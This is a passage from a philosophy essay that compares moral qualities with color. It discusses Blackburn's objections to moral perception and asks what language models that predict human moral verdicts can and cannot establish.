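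A defender of the comparison can accept all this, because responses might still fix which features make acts wrong, even though a person who makes a moral judgment must have some such feature in mind. Blackburn himself explains the demand for reasons while holding that moral judgments express attitudes. He says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain, not because people dislike it. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* objects that this doesn't distinguish wrongness from sweetness, since a pastry cook could equally say that sugar, not human taste, makes brownies sweet. So the demand for reasons doesn't by itself show that wrongness is independent of human responses.

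If a model predicts that 92% of careful readers would condemn Dana's lie, the prediction may be excellent evidence that something was wrong with the lie, but the readers' condemnation is not what made it wrong. Zangwill compares moral norms with those of sport. A referee disallows a goal because of where the striker was standing, and it would be odd to give as the reason that every other referee would have disallowed it too. Even if people condemned all wrong acts and no others in every possible case, their condemnation need not be what makes those acts wrong. Similarly, every good thing belongs to the set of good things, but nothing is good because it belongs to that set.

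Testers can check whether a model's verdicts depend on suitable features. They could describe Dana's lie in four versions, with and without Omar's savings and with and without a remark about his lunch. The verdict should change with the savings but not with the remark. If a model judges two cases differently, testers could ask it which difference matters, then remove that difference and see whether the verdicts agree.

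These tests can't produce a complete list of features, because the same feature may count in one case and not in another. Zangwill holds that what makes one act wrong may not be enough to make another wrong, since something else may defeat it. If Dana tells Omar that she loved his novel, this may be wrong because it will cost him his savings. Her words would not have been wrong in the same way if he had asked her to praise the book to help him rehearse for a play. A color calculation has no such exceptions, since equal tristimulus values indicate a match for the standard observer whatever else is true of the paint.

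#### Refusing to give reasons

Blackburn also saw a danger in comparing moral judgment with sight. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complancency*, discuss his example of a boarding school bully who teases a shy new boy. If people simply see moral features, the bully has an excuse to ignore his critics, because he can say that he sees nothing wrong with teasing and that they are the blind ones.

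Ross and Turner think McDowell can answer this. People learn to see moral features, as a listener can learn to hear jazz as more than noise, so a bully who doesn't see the wrong may still learn to see it. They add that Blackburn's own theory has no better way to change the bully's mind, since it too relies on teaching him different moral goals.

Reasons can change a moral response, but no argument will make a white wall look black. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* describes how someone who reacts to an act as cruel may find that she can't justify the reaction, and over time may stop having it. If a company defended its model's verdict on a complaint by saying only that the model had detected misconduct, the employee who lost would have no reasons to answer, and people reading the verdict would have no chance to find out whether their own response needed correcting.

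### No organ for wrongness

Blackburn thinks that the defects of character behind moral blindness are not open to scientific study in the way that a failing eye is, and that people are less likely to notice them. If a sense fails, he writes, the person knows at once, but "we cannot become corrupt overnight", and a really coarse man thinks that other people are too fastidious.

The contrast is too sharp. Many color-blind people don't know that they are color-blind, and an older man may not notice that his lenses have yellowed over forty years. An optometrist can show him with a test he has no reason to dispute, but the coarse man will dispute any test that counts his coarseness as a defect. Developers can face either situation with a model. If it overlooked Omar's savings, they can show this by pointing to the sentence in the story. If it took the savings into account but treated them as unimportant,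 they need to make a moral judgment of their own to call that a fault, so Wright's objection about choosing judges applies.

People can perceive something without having a special organ for it. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* proposes sadness as a better comparison for moral value than color. People can see sadness in a face or hear it in a voice, and they get better at this with experience. A language model may even benefit from the difference between color and moral value, because a written description can be enough to recognize a cruel act but not to measure a paint. The comparison with sadness still leaves the problem of choosing judges, since the essay concedes that normal conditions for seeing a sad face are hard to describe except as those in which suitable observers see that it is sad.

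Blackburn mainly objects that talk of moral perception explains too little. As Kodama reports it, people judge shapes as they do because the shapes affect them causally. They use "red" correctly because they know how their own vision compares with other people's, and they call a thing red only if most people would in good light. Blackburn thinks neither explanation works for wrongness. He finds no causal path like the one for shape, and the agreement of a whole community can't settle whether something is wrong because the community itself may have deteriorated. Kodama doubts that this refutes McDowell, since Blackburn and McDowell disagree about what secondary qualities are.

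The objection is right that people's responses don't settle moral questions as conclusively as they settle questions about color. A model's agreement with people therefore can't justify the same trust as a colorimeter's agreement with them.

Kodama lists three more of Blackburn's differences, which matter less here. Moral practices vary with ways of life far more than color perception does, which is a reason to make separate predictions for each society. A person can see that a thing is red and not care, but Blackburn thinks nobody can perceive that an act is wrong and not care. If he is right, a model that doesn't care about anything can't perceive wrongness, but it can still predict who will perceive it. The meaning of "good" also often depends on a role, so a man who sends his own son on a dangerous mission might be doing something good as a commander and bad as a father. Users can state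 the role in the question to deal with this. The meaning of color words also depends somewhat on what they describe, since white wine is yellow and red hair is usually closer to orange.

### Wrongness as a primary quality

In *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, Cuneo (2001) finds several of the best-known objections to the comparison inconclusive, but he thinks there are other good reasons to reject it. He also thinks moral realists should defend what he calls a "primary" account of moral qualities.

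If moral qualities are more like shape than color, a model could match everyone's considered judgment and still be wrong. Cuneo's conclusion allows for a moral instrument, but matching human responses would not make its judgments correct in the way it makes a colorimeter's readings correct.

### Which moral instruments the differences rule out

None of the differences rules out every moral instrument. A difference could do that only if it prevented models from predicting even the current average response, and models already predict that average well for everyday norms in the United States. The differences do limit what a model's answers can establish beyond that average.

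| Difference | Consequence for a model that predicts responses |
|---|---|
| Merit | Limits it: predicting approval doesn't establish what merits approval |
| Changed responses | Limits it: new ratings can't show whether people have improved or deteriorated |
| Demand for reasons | Limits it: a correct prediction gives no reason why the act is wrong |
| No moral sense organ | Limits it: finding faults in its moral outlook takes moral judgment |
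| Moral qualities as primary | Limits it: human responses, even idealized ones, become evidence only |
| Painting over a deed | Leaves it untouched, provided the description is honest |
| Caring about what one perceives | Leaves it untouched |
| Dependence on a role | Leaves it untouched, provided the question states the role |

How much the limits matter depends on what someone wants to know. A pollster who wants to know how the public would rate Dana's lie can ignore all five. Someone who wants to know how people would rate it in good conditions, or after full reflection, can ignore merit and the demand for reasons when reading the prediction, but has to consider both when deciding which conditions are good or what counts as reflecting well. If Dana wants to know whether she did wrong, she has to consider all five limits.
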